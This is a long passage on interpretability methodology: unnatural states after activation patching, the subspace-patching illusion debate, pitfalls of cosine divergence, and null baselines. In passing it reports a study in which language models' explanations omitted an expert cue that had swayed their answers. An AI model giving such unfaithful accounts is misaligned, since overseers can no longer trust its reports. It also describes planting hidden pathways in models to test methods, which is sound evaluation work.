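In a recurrent network, an unnatural state feeds into the next step. Suppose two units always have the same activity on natural inputs, and the recurrent weights multiply any difference between them by k at each step. If a swap at one step makes the units differ by 2, then five steps later they differ by 0.06 if k is 0.5, or by 15.2 if k is 1.5, unless they saturate first. Ordinary recordings can't be used to measure k, because the difference is always zero. For the same reason, training has no effect on k unless it includes noise that pushes the units apart.

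If the disturbance from an intervention shrinks, the network may correct it before producing an answer, and a unit that matters can look irrelevant. If the disturbance grows, a late answer mostly reflects how the network responds to a state it would never normally reach. Overwriting a unit at every step renews the disturbance each time, so the network has no time to recover.

A disturbed network can also return to a natural pattern without returning to a natural state. In the averaging network used earlier to compare one-step and sustained swaps, a one-step swap leaves both units at 0. The units agree again, as they do in every natural run, but the value 0 never occurs in the base run or the donor run. It therefore makes sense to save the whole hidden state at each step after a swap and compare it with natural states, which takes very little compute in a small network.

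### The argument over subspace patching

Researchers first argued about dormant pathways in connection with learned directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), and the output y = 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second has a strong connection but is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

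Swapping along the direction that weights the first two units equally still replaces x completely. With 1 as the base and 5 as the donor, the hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The difference between the runs along this direction comes from the disconnected unit, and the swap moves part of it to the dormant unit. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion.

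They then looked for it in GPT-2 small, on the two-name task. They used DAS to find one direction in a single layer's MLP (the feed-forward part of a transformer layer) and another in the running total that all layers add to. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Place | Learned direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | All activity at that place |
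|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| running total | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, but the direction in the running total loses almost none. Makelov and colleagues concluded that DAS can find both genuine and illusory directions. They recommended using it at bottlenecks such as the running total and checking the result by other means.

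Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects the right answer. In the three-unit example, everyone agrees that the third unit carries x. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a part that the output weights cancel, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Without that part, the swap from 1 to 5 gives an output of only 1.8, so 80% of the effect disappears and the test labels the third unit an illusion. Wu and colleagues argued that such results simply reflect how networks spread information over many units.

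They also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak, because swapping the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, pointing out that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that shifts the preference by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

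Wu and colleagues are right that losing the disconnected part proves little by itself. The whole-MLP result doesn't depend on that test and is harder to dismiss. Swapping all of the MLP's activity slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that two signals inside the MLP could in principle cancel out, but they found an even stronger direction of this kind after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. That suggests the direction depends little on anything the MLP learned.

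The dispute was hard to settle because nobody knew which pathways GPT-2 uses. Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. These pathways do nothing on any of the test prompts. Switching the pathways off after a successful intervention shows whether the success depended on them.

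On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", Liu and Chen trained DAS with the planted pathways in place. When the pathways pushed units outside their natural range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes got most of their margin from the planted route. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from 0.2% in one GPT-2 condition to 76% in one Qwen2.5-7B condition. The illusion is therefore a real risk when a dormant route is easier to find than the normal one. Because the pathways were artificial, these results can't show how often real networks contain dormant routes. A researcher who swaps every neuron and keeps the one with the largest effect is also searching, and could pick a unit similar to unit a for the same reason.

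### Checking for unnatural states

An obvious check is to measure the distance from the altered state to the nearest natural one. In the network with d, the states (−1, +1) and (+1, −1) are both at a distance of 2 from each natural state of a and b, but only (−1, +1) activates d. The distance therefore shows that a state is unusual, but not whether it affected the answer.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares its altered states with natural variation over 3,000 trials. It reports that the altered states' cosine similarity to the originals stayed above 0.99, and describes this as well within the natural range. But the middle 90% of natural pairs had similarities between 0.997 and 1.000, so an altered state at 0.992 would be above 0.99 and still unusual. An extreme change to one unit may also barely alter the cosine similarity between states with thousands of values.

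*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags a component when its state is more than 2 units from its average. It measures this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the normal spread and correlation of the component's values. If the swap also has a substantial effect, the library labels the divergence pernicious. However, in a component with 64 values, an ordinary state typically lies about 8 units from the average, so the threshold would flag ordinary states too. The rule also can't distinguish a hidden pathway from a genuine cause, since both can have large effects.

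Liu and Chen tested whether distance measures place successes that relied on a planted pathway farther from natural states than genuine ones. On the "he" or "she" task, two standard measures did so only 21% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the misleading successes tended to be closer to natural states. A likely reason is that a small push is enough to trigger a planted pathway, while a genuine change of answer often needs a larger one.

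Matched donors differ from the base as little as possible, which keeps the push small. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), for example, takes its donor states from another run of the same prompt. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues explain why similarity helps. They call the difference between the effects of a swap and its reverse the interaction, because it measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the network. For unit a, putting the donor's value into the x = +1 run lowers the output by 3, while restoring the +1 value in the x = −1 run leaves the output unchanged, so the whole effect is interaction.

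They prove that the interaction is zero if the later computation is linear over the states involved. Otherwise, its maximum size depends on how much the component's activity changes, how much the rest of the network's activity differs between the two runs, and how sharply the later computation curves. In GPT-2 small, the rankings of attention heads from the two directions had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The correlation fell to about 0.51 on two other tasks, where the prompts were less similar.

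Even a closely matched donor can trigger a hidden pathway, as in the network with d, where the base and donor differ by a single bit. A large interaction between two units is a reason to look more closely, but it can also arise when the network normally combines them, for instance because it needs both to reach an answer.

A graded intervention moves the unit only part of the way to its donor value. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) uses strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, in both directions. Applied to the x = +1 run, the same strengths give:

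| Strength | Output when moving a | Output when moving b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 |

Moving b changes the output steadily, while moving a has no effect until halfway and then changes it steeply. The sudden start could indicate a hidden pathway, but a genuine threshold would look the same, and a hidden pathway with a low threshold could respond almost from the beginning. The intermediate states are also unnatural, since no input gives either unit a value of 0.5.

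In their own check, Liu and Chen record the range of each neuron downstream of the intervention in natural runs that end in the same answer, then repeat the intervention with those neurons confined to their ranges. If the answer loses much of its margin, it depended on unusual activity. In the network with d, the natural range of d is just 0, so confining d to that range returns the output to 1, undoing the flip.

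This check ranked misleading successes above genuine ones 82% to 100% of the time when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, it did so 39% to 70% of the time on the three larger models. Moving the later activity towards nearby natural combinations beforehand raised this to between 73% and 85% in most of those cases, but the check still did no better than guessing on the "he" or "she" task in Qwen2.5-7B.

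In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range activity. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it would normally find, 49 of its 154 successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B appeared to depend heavily on such activity. The low rate for standard methods suggests that they rarely succeed through pathways that drive single neurons to unusual values. It provides very little evidence about pathways that use unnatural combinations of values, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of the successes that depended on planted pathways of that kind.

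## Cosine divergence as a measure of effect

After a knockout or a swap, a researcher needs a number for how much the network changed. A common choice is the cosine divergence between a vector u from the normal run and the matching vector v from the altered run:

D = 1 − u·v / (|u| |v|)

Here u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so D is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

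The vectors can be hidden states at one moment, output vectors, or whole trajectories, with the values from every step joined into one vector. For ten units and 50 steps, that vector has 500 entries.

Averaging activity over time before computing D can hide a change in the order in which units are active. Suppose two units are active in turn, (1, 0) and then (0, 1), and an intervention reverses the order. D is 1 at each step and 1 for the concatenated trajectories. If the researcher first averages each unit's activity over time, both runs give (0.5, 0.5) and D is 0.

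Averaging D itself can also hide a brief effect. If an intervention turns the state by a right angle at only one step in 100, the average D is 0.01. Laying the steps end to end also gives 0.01 if all the states have the same length, and less if activity is low at the affected step, because steps with more activity count for more. Plotting D at every step shows the effect, but it won't identify a simple delay. If a rhythm arrives a quarter of a cycle late, the end-to-end D is 1 even though the rhythm is intact.

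Averaging over trials carries a similar risk. In *Geometric Reliability of Neural Population Codes*, Raju (2026) computed cosine distances between the average responses of mouse neurons to different stimuli. Two halves of a recording session agreed slightly better when each half mixed early and late trials than when one half contained the early trials and the other the late ones, so mixing the trials concealed some drift.

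### The change a knockout makes by itself

Suppose the silenced unit i held a share s of the hidden state's squared length, so that s = h_i² / |h|². If nothing else changes, then

u·v = (1 − s)|h|² and |v| = √(1 − s) |h|,

which makes the cosine √(1 − s) and gives

D = 1 − √(1 − s).

This happens even if nothing downstream responds. In the three-unit network, where y = a + 0.5b + 0c, each unit accounts for a third of the squared length, so knocking out any of them gives D = 0.184, even c, which has no effect on y. With 16 equally active units, each knockout gives 0.032. Ranking units by this D is the same as ranking them by squared activity, which requires no intervention. Swaps have the same problem, since reversing a unit's sign gives D = 2s, or 0.667 for each of the three units.

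The researcher should therefore leave the altered unit out of the comparison or measure the effect further downstream. If the unit is left out, any remaining divergence must come from the rest of the network. In the three-unit network, this gives D = 0 for all three knockouts, which is correct in that none of the units affects another, but it misses the effects of a and b on the output.

Computing D at this network's output doesn't help, because the output is a single number. D is 0 when two numbers have the same sign and 2 when they have opposite signs, so it shows only whether the answer flipped. Measuring the effect on the output requires the margin instead.

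In a recurrent network, a unit held at zero throughout the run must be excluded from the comparison at every step. A unit whose activity is swapped for only one step can be included again from the next step. Hawes and Nolan avoided the problem by measuring where the network stopped on the track instead of how its hidden state changed.

### Length, offsets and empty states

D ignores length. Halving every unit's activity gives D = 0, although in the three-unit network it also halves the margin.

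Some small networks store information in the length of their activation vectors. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. Networks with 48 or 64 units stored the symbols on top of one another at different scales, which the researchers compared to the layers of an onion. Swaps that assumed a separate set of directions for each position almost never worked in these networks. Replacing a symbol at the right scale worked 83% of the time with 48 units and 87% with 64. The largest networks did learn a separate set of directions for each position.

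D can detect changes to such a code, but it weights the symbols very unequally. Suppose the hidden state is p + 0.1q, where p and q are perpendicular vectors of equal length, each representing one symbol. Replacing p with a third vector perpendicular to both gives D = 0.99, while replacing q instead gives D = 0.01, even though either change makes the network repeat one symbol wrongly.

Vector length can matter in large models too. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) tested how well a score based on the movement of a language model's hidden state predicts whether the model's answer is right. In reasoning models, cosine versions of the score did much worse than versions based on ordinary distance, but in some other models they did as well or better.

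A large average shared by all states pushes D towards zero. For example, the states (11, 9) and (9, 11) have a D of 0.02, but subtracting the shared average of 10 leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which have a D of 2. A large average in just one unit is enough to cause this. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that in two layers of the language model XLNet, a single dimension out of 768 contributed about 99% or more of the average cosine between random words. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) reported cosines near 1.000 for essentially any pair of words until the first position in the text, where activity is unusually large, was left out.

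The usual remedy is to standardise each unit by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This needs care in a small network because it magnifies units that barely vary and fails for dormant units, whose standard deviation is zero.

Units that are never negative, such as ReLU units, limit D to at most 1. They also make states more similar. According to a formula in *Better NTK Conditioning* (2023), a wide ReLU layer with random weights turns two inputs at right angles into states with a cosine of 1/π, so D falls from 1 to 0.68. A second such layer lowers it to 0.51. *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry* (2018) shows that the average cosine in such networks keeps rising towards 1 with depth. Training can change this, but the same D may still mean different things in different layers.

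D is undefined if either vector is zero, because a zero vector has no direction. This can easily happen when a researcher silences the only active unit in a small ReLU network. D is defined but unreliable when the vectors are close to zero. For example, (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) are at right angles, although the difference between them may be negligible. It makes sense to decide beforehand how to treat such trials and to report how many there were.

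### Chance values in small networks

The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on data privacy, gives the exact distribution. The probability density of a cosine c is proportional to (1 − c²)^((n−3)/2), which leads to these ranges:

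| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Middle 95% of D |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.05 to 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.12 to 1.88 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.52 to 1.48 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.80 to 1.20 |

In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely. Two unrelated directions then have a D of 0.184 or less about 9% of the time, so two vectors in a network this small can easily look similar by chance.

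The number of units can also be too large a value for n in 1/√n. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026) shows that an effective dimension replaces n when some units vary much more than others, or when many vary together. A common estimate of this dimension is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the principal components. It equals the number of units when the variances are all equal and 1 when a single component has all the variance.

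Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found that the 95th percentile of chance cosines was 0.26 in the language model OLMo-3, which had an effective dimension of 43. It was 0.90 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.995 in Qwen2.5-7B, because their effective dimensions were only 1.5 and 1.0. A cosine of 0.9 would therefore be well above chance in OLMo-3 but not in Qwen. Standardising each dimension raised the effective dimensions of Llama and Qwen to 89 and 39. Random directions are only one possible comparison for D, and often not the best one for a knockout.

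### What the other measures answer

The table shows five measures of the effect of knockouts in the three-unit network when x = +1. The KL divergence is calculated by treating the output y as the log-odds of a positive answer.

| Measure | Question it answers | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine divergence of the hidden state | Did the pattern of activity change direction? | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
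| Euclidean distance between hidden states | How far did the activity move? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in margin | How much closer is the answer to flipping? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| KL divergence of the output | How much did the predicted probabilities change? | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0 |
| Accuracy lost | How many more answers are wrong? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Euclidean (straight-line) distance does reflect a change in length, but it includes the same mechanical effect as D. It also depends on the scale of the activity, so values from different layers or networks are hard to compare.

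Margin and KL divergence both rank a and b correctly and give c a zero. They differ when an intervention helps on some inputs and hurts on others. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out that the change in a margin can be positive or negative, while KL divergence is never negative. Gains and losses can therefore cancel in an average margin, but both raise the average KL divergence, which doesn't distinguish help from harm. When there are many possible answers, KL divergence also measures changes among answers the researcher doesn't care about.

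Even closely related output measures can make different parts of a model look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) swapped activity in GPT-2 XL while the model recalled facts. The position of the subject's last word looked more important when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer than when they measured its margin over another answer.

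D is a poor choice for the scores that a network converts into probabilities. If three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, adding 10 to every score gives D = 0.18, although softmax, the usual conversion function, produces the same probabilities as before. Halving the original scores gives D = 0, although the top answer's probability falls from 67% to 51%. The KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is zero in the first case and positive in the second.

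### Similar states that work differently

Even after the researcher has dealt with all of these problems, a small D doesn't guarantee a small effect. Suppose the hidden state is (100, 1) and the output depends only on the sign of the second unit. Silencing that unit gives a D of only about 0.00005, but it removes the only information that determines the output.

*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for transformers. The paper studies a popular score for a layer's importance, the D between the layer's input and output. For any positive score, however small, it is possible to construct a transformer whose lowest-scoring layer has that score and where removing that layer takes accuracy from perfect to zero. In this transformer, the layer makes a slight change that later layers amplify,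 while other layers make large changes that don't affect the answer.

Real models showed a milder form of the problem. Layer 16 of OLMo had a very low score, but removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. The correlation between score and accuracy had a magnitude of 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. The study also reports that the score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. Exact agreement on 28 ranks is a strict standard, so this figure overstates the problem, but 53.6% of the ranks were substantially wrong.

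Timkey and van Schijndel found a similar mismatch for single dimensions. They set each dimension to zero in turn and used KL divergence to measure how much the predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the models' behaviour, although the mismatch was smaller in the last layer of BERT.

A more direct test is to put a similar state into a network and see whether the network can use it. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, did this with two language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They fitted a linear map from the smaller model's hidden states to the larger model's. The mapped states had an average cosine of 0.974 with the larger model's own states, or a D of 0.026. They then inserted the mapped states into the larger model while it answered 396 multi-step reasoning questions.

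| State inserted into the larger model | Answers containing the right phrase |
|---|---|
| none | 8.8% |
| its own state | 8.8% |
| translated state | 0.3% |
| translated state, rescaled to the normal length | 0.8% |
| translated state from another question | 0.5% |
| random state of normal length | 0% |

Part of the problem was that the translated states were too short. Their average length was about 0.85, compared with 68.7 for the model's own states, because Zhang and Xin had fitted the map to states rescaled to length 1. Cosine does not depend on length, so it did not reflect this difference. But correcting the length recovered very little, so the remaining error in direction must also have mattered.

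That error is larger than it may seem from a cosine of 0.974. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2D, so vectors of length 68.7 with a D of 0.026 are about 16 apart. If the states for different questions mostly share a large average, an error of 16 could easily exceed the differences between questions. The results are consistent with this, since translating the right question's state did hardly any better than using a state from another question, which did poorly.

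The experiment is limited because the larger model answered fewer than one question in ten correctly at baseline, and Zhang and Xin tested only one pair of models, one layer and one kind of map. Performance stayed near that baseline when they added a small amount of the translated state instead of replacing the original.

Cárdenas Piepereit got a mixed result with other models. For three pairs of models, his learned maps picked out the right one of 20 states 45–50% of the time, against 5% by chance. When he inserted the mapped states during text generation, only one pair showed an effect. Its output matched the source question in 7 of 30 trials, and in none when he inserted the state for a different question. Mistral-7B was the receiving model in both of the other pairs.

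Cosine can still be a useful predictor in some settings. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compared features from separately trained sparse autoencoders and tested whether removing one had the same effect on the output as removing the other. A rule based on the cosine between the features' directions agreed with this test on 2,505 of the 2,560 pairs used to fit it. On other data, a rule based on the error in the layer's activity agreed with the test more often than the cosine rule did.

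The cosine between two features doesn't measure whether they are active on the same inputs. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) gives an example in which two features have exactly the same direction, and so a cosine of 1, but are never active on the same input. Removing one therefore has no effect on any input where the other matters.

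## Choosing a null baseline

A null baseline shows what comparable interventions do when the hypothesis is false. A good one keeps everything about the real intervention except the property under test. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) splits this rule into three steps: match the control to the real intervention in every other respect that could affect the result, remove the identity of the variable under test, and measure anything the matching left unequal. The evidence is how much the real effect exceeds the control's.

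Swaps between random pairs of inputs are easy to run, but they often break this rule. Suppose a network reports parity, with x = +1 for odd and −1 for even, on sequences that are either long (z = +1) or short (z = −1). Unit u holds x + 3z, unit v holds −3z, and the output is u + v, which equals x. Swapping u between inputs that differ only in parity changes the output by 2, which flips the answer. Swapping u between random pairs changes the output by 3.5 on average, because many of those pairs also differ in length. Since 2 is less than 3.5, u fails the test, even though it is the only unit that carries parity.

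The same null can also make v look as if it carries the parity. Suppose all the odd sequences in the test are long and all the even ones are short. Swapping v between an odd and an even sequence always moves the output by 6, while the average for random pairs is 3. The right control is a donor with the same parity and a different length. Swapping in v from that donor also moves the output by 6, so the odd-even swap has no excess over the control.

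Each kind of control excludes a different rival explanation:

| Control | Rival explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|
| The run's own values | A bug in the code changes the output |
| Random units matched for layer and activity | Changing any similar units would do the same |
| A random direction of equal size | Any push of that size would do the same |
| A donor with the same answer | Activity from any other input would do the same |
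| Shuffled donors or labels | The method gives this result whatever the data mean |
| An untrained or re-randomised network | The architecture and the inputs give this result without any learning |

### Faults in the code

Self-substitution puts a run's own values back into it. *Which Differences Matter?* (2026) requires the self-substituted run to make the same choices as the original, with probabilities within 0.00001. *RouteVerify* (2026) also repeats the run without substitution. If the plain repeat matches the original but the self-substituted run doesn't, the fault is in the step that writes the values.

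Self-substitution can still miss a serious fault. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* found that its two versions of the same knockout disagreed because one zeroed the wrong values. GPT-2 joins the outputs of its attention heads end to end, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. The faulty version zeroed a slice after the mixing, so it removed a little of every head instead of all of one. It came from existing code that nobody had checked. Self-substitution would not have exposed the fault, because writing a slice's own values back changes nothing, even if it is the wrong slice.

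The audit therefore starts with more direct tests on a small model. These confirm that the knockout zeroes only the requested head's numbers, and that switching the knockout off restores the original output exactly.

### Matched units

With the corrected code, the audit looked for heads that help GPT-2 small continue a repeated sequence of four words. It chose the five most important heads on half of the examples and measured their effects on the other half. Knocking out one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average. The average for 1,000 random sets of five heads was 0.029, and no set reached 0.412. This gives p = 0.001, where p is roughly the share of control results at least as large as the real one.

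Four of the five heads were in the first two layers. Early heads may matter more because later layers depend on them, so the audit also drew 1,000 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen five. These sets had a higher average effect, 0.051, but the five chosen heads still had a larger effect than any of them.

Control units should also be about as active as the unit under test, and their activity should vary about as much. If half of a network's units are almost silent, knocking one of them out usually does very little, so knocking out any active unit will have a larger effect than about half of the knockouts in a null built from random units.

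*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) compares a candidate circuit, a set of components that supposedly produces a behaviour, with random circuits, and shows how the choice of random circuits makes the test easier or harder. Random circuits of the same size as the candidate are fairly easy to beat, and easier still if they are drawn only from components outside it. Larger random circuits are harder to beat, because some will contain the whole candidate and should do about as well.

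### Specificity

The five heads beat random heads, which shows that they matter for copying, but they might matter just as much for other tasks. The audit checked this by subtracting their effect on addition problems from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the five heads and 0.011 for random ones (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun with 500 examples, planned in advance, the five heads' difference fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). Because the evidence weakened as the sample grew, we have no good reason to call these heads specific to copying in GPT-2. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the chosen heads passed the same test (p = 0.001).

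A floor effect could have hidden this problem. Accuracy on the addition problems was already zero, so if the audit had measured accuracy, any heads that hurt copying would have looked perfectly specific to copying. Log-probability avoids this, but it's hard to say how much it matters if a model becomes slightly less likely to give an answer it never gives anyway. A comparison task that the model can do would be better.

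*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found circuits that passed a test against a random null but were barely specific to their task. For most of its six tasks, removing the task's circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The difference was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the method used to find the circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks, which many tasks probably need. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points. A random set is therefore the wrong null for a claim about one task, and another task's circuit is a better one.

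The 2026 paper *When Circuits Are Too Broad* proposes a set of "unit tests" for specificity, named after the small automatic checks that programmers write for their code. A proposed mechanism should keep working when irrelevant details of the input change and fail on inputs that look similar but lack the relevant property. Intervening on it should leave other behaviours unchanged and work better than simple interventions with the same budget. The paper also plots the effect on the target behaviour against the damage to other behaviours at several strengths, since an intervention may work only when it is strong enough to damage everything. In a small pilot on DistilGPT2, measuring only the target behaviour missed failures involving particular words and negation.

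These tests are easy to write for a parity network. Adding zeros to a sequence doesn't change its parity, so a swap that works should still work afterwards. A donor with two extra ones differs more from the base than a donor with one extra, but it has the same parity as the base, so swapping in its parity unit's activity should not change the answer.

### Control donors

The choice of control donor can change the conclusion completely. *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (2026) tried to recover a language model's answers to 31 puzzles by substituting activity from various sources:

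| Source of the activity | Answers recovered |
|---|---|
| The same puzzle's clean run | 19 (61%) |
| One fixed donor for every puzzle | 17 (55%) |
| A random source | 12 (39%) |
| Zeros | 5 (16%) |

One fixed donor, which contains nothing about most of the puzzles, did almost as well as the clean run. The difference was two puzzles, which could easily be luck. A researcher who compared the clean run only with zeros would report a gain of 45 percentage points and might credit it to information about the puzzle.

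Eftekharizadeh found a similar problem when studying how language models explain their answers. The models were told that an expert had picked a particular wrong option, and in three models this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. To test whether the explanation still depended on the cue, Eftekharizadeh copied activity from the moment of answering into the later run that produced the explanation. This moved the model's predictions by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the cue. Copying activity from a run whose cue named a different option moved them by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting outside activity. When the cue in the copied run named an option that didn't exist, the effect was about ten times as large.

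Control donors can be chosen more selectively. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) substituted activity at three positions in a prompt and compared the result with 50 substitutions from randomly chosen other items. The right item's activity did better than all 50 in every model. Because items differ in many ways, the study also replaced the activity at only one of the three positions with another item's and kept the other two matched. Recovery fell for every item, which is better evidence that the activity at that position carried something particular to the item.

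It also helps to separate the answer from the variable that leads to it. A donor with the same rule but a different answer should change nothing if the unit carries the rule, and a donor with the same answer but a different rule should change nothing if the unit carries only the answer. *Which Differences Matter?* uses both kinds of donor. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses donors that follow the same rule with different symbols, and requires the matched donor to outperform them. If the paper claimed only that the heads carry an abstract rule, these donors should work as well as the matched one, so they would test the claim rather than serve as a null.

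*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) makes a control donor by shuffling the 128 numbers in an attention head's output, which keeps the vector's length and values but destroys its pattern. In a small network, shuffling can give a unit a value it never normally takes. If the shuffled donor has a different effect, the unnatural state may be the cause, rather than the missing information. A real donor with the same answer is less likely to cause this problem, so it makes sense to use both controls.

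### Random directions and shuffled labels

For a substitution, *RouteVerify* replaces the difference between the donor and the base with a vector of the same length in a random direction. This tests whether any change of that size would have the same effect. This null is often easy to beat, because a network's activity usually varies along relatively few directions and most random changes lie mostly outside them.

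Eftekharizadeh compared two stricter nulls on the same expert cue. In Llama-3.2-3B, fitted directions accounted for about 95% of the variation in how the hidden state changed when the cue named a different option. Erasing the relevant direction moved the model's predictions only 0.28% as far as changing the cue would, though the effect was clearly above zero.

The first null, called a covariance-matched null, was a random direction drawn to match the normal spread and correlations of the activity. The real direction beat it in all three repeats. For the shuffled-label null, Eftekharizadeh scrambled which option each cue named and reran the whole fitting procedure. The resulting directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The result therefore failed the rule set beforehand, which required the upper confidence limit for this share to be below 50%.

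The shuffled-label null was stricter than the covariance-matched null because it used the same data and fitting procedure as the real direction. The real and shuffled directions are both weighted sums of the same recorded changes in the hidden state, while a covariance-matched direction only has to match the covariance of ordinary activity. If fitting a direction to those changes tends to produce one that affects the output whatever the labels are, only the shuffled-label null will show it.

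This baseline may even be too strict. About 95% of the variation in the recorded changes comes from which options the cues name, so a weighted sum of those changes probably still contains a lot of information about the cue, even with the wrong labels. The failure shows that the effect isn't specific to the fitted pair of options, but it is weaker evidence that the cue plays no part. Eftekharizadeh notes that scrambling also changes which pairs of options occur together, and concludes only that the study did not establish a causal role.

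Interventions along directions of equal length can still differ in size. If the hidden state is (3, 1), erasing the direction (1, 0) removes 3, but erasing (0, 1) removes only 1. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed Eftekharizadeh's test when the intervention replaced the cue's component instead of erasing it. But the change along the real direction was about three times as large as along the shuffled ones and twelve times as large as along the covariance-matched ones, so the model could have passed simply because the change was larger. A researcher should therefore record how far each intervention moved the state.

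### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems. It describes a test in which BERT, a language model, processed 300 sentences from film reviews after all of its weights had been replaced with random numbers. Some of the activity still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this from the activity better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations. It is harder to catch results that easily beat chance but are no better than those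 from an untrained network.

As a remedy, the paper repeated the whole analysis on 100 networks with BERT's architecture and random weights, and compared them with the trained BERT. The probe predicted sentiment better than guessing from every layer of the trained model, often by a lot, but no layer's results were distinguishable from those of the random networks. When the probe predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable. The other layers may still contain the information, because the words themselves reveal much of it and it survives a pass through random layers.

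It also matters which weights are randomised. In a test with place names, the paper kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input, and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38, while the trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end. A null that also randomised the embeddings would have credited the layers with geographic information already present at the input.

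Untrained networks are also useful for testing interventions. A whole-state swap succeeds even in an untrained recurrent network, so its success in a trained network is not evidence of learning. The paper describes beating a random network as "a low bar", and a trained network will often beat one simply because it can do the task. Partly trained networks and networks with only one layer randomised are also useful comparisons.

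### When rejecting the nulls is not enough

A test can reject every null and still accept many wrong explanations. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) labelled each sparse autoencoder feature with the word that most often followed when the feature was active. The labelling test rejected all 16 deliberately meaningless features. However, only 45% of strongly labelled features passed a causal test, in which removing the feature had to harm predictions of the word in its label more than other predictions. The pass rate for control features with similar activity was 0.5%, so the labels were still informative.

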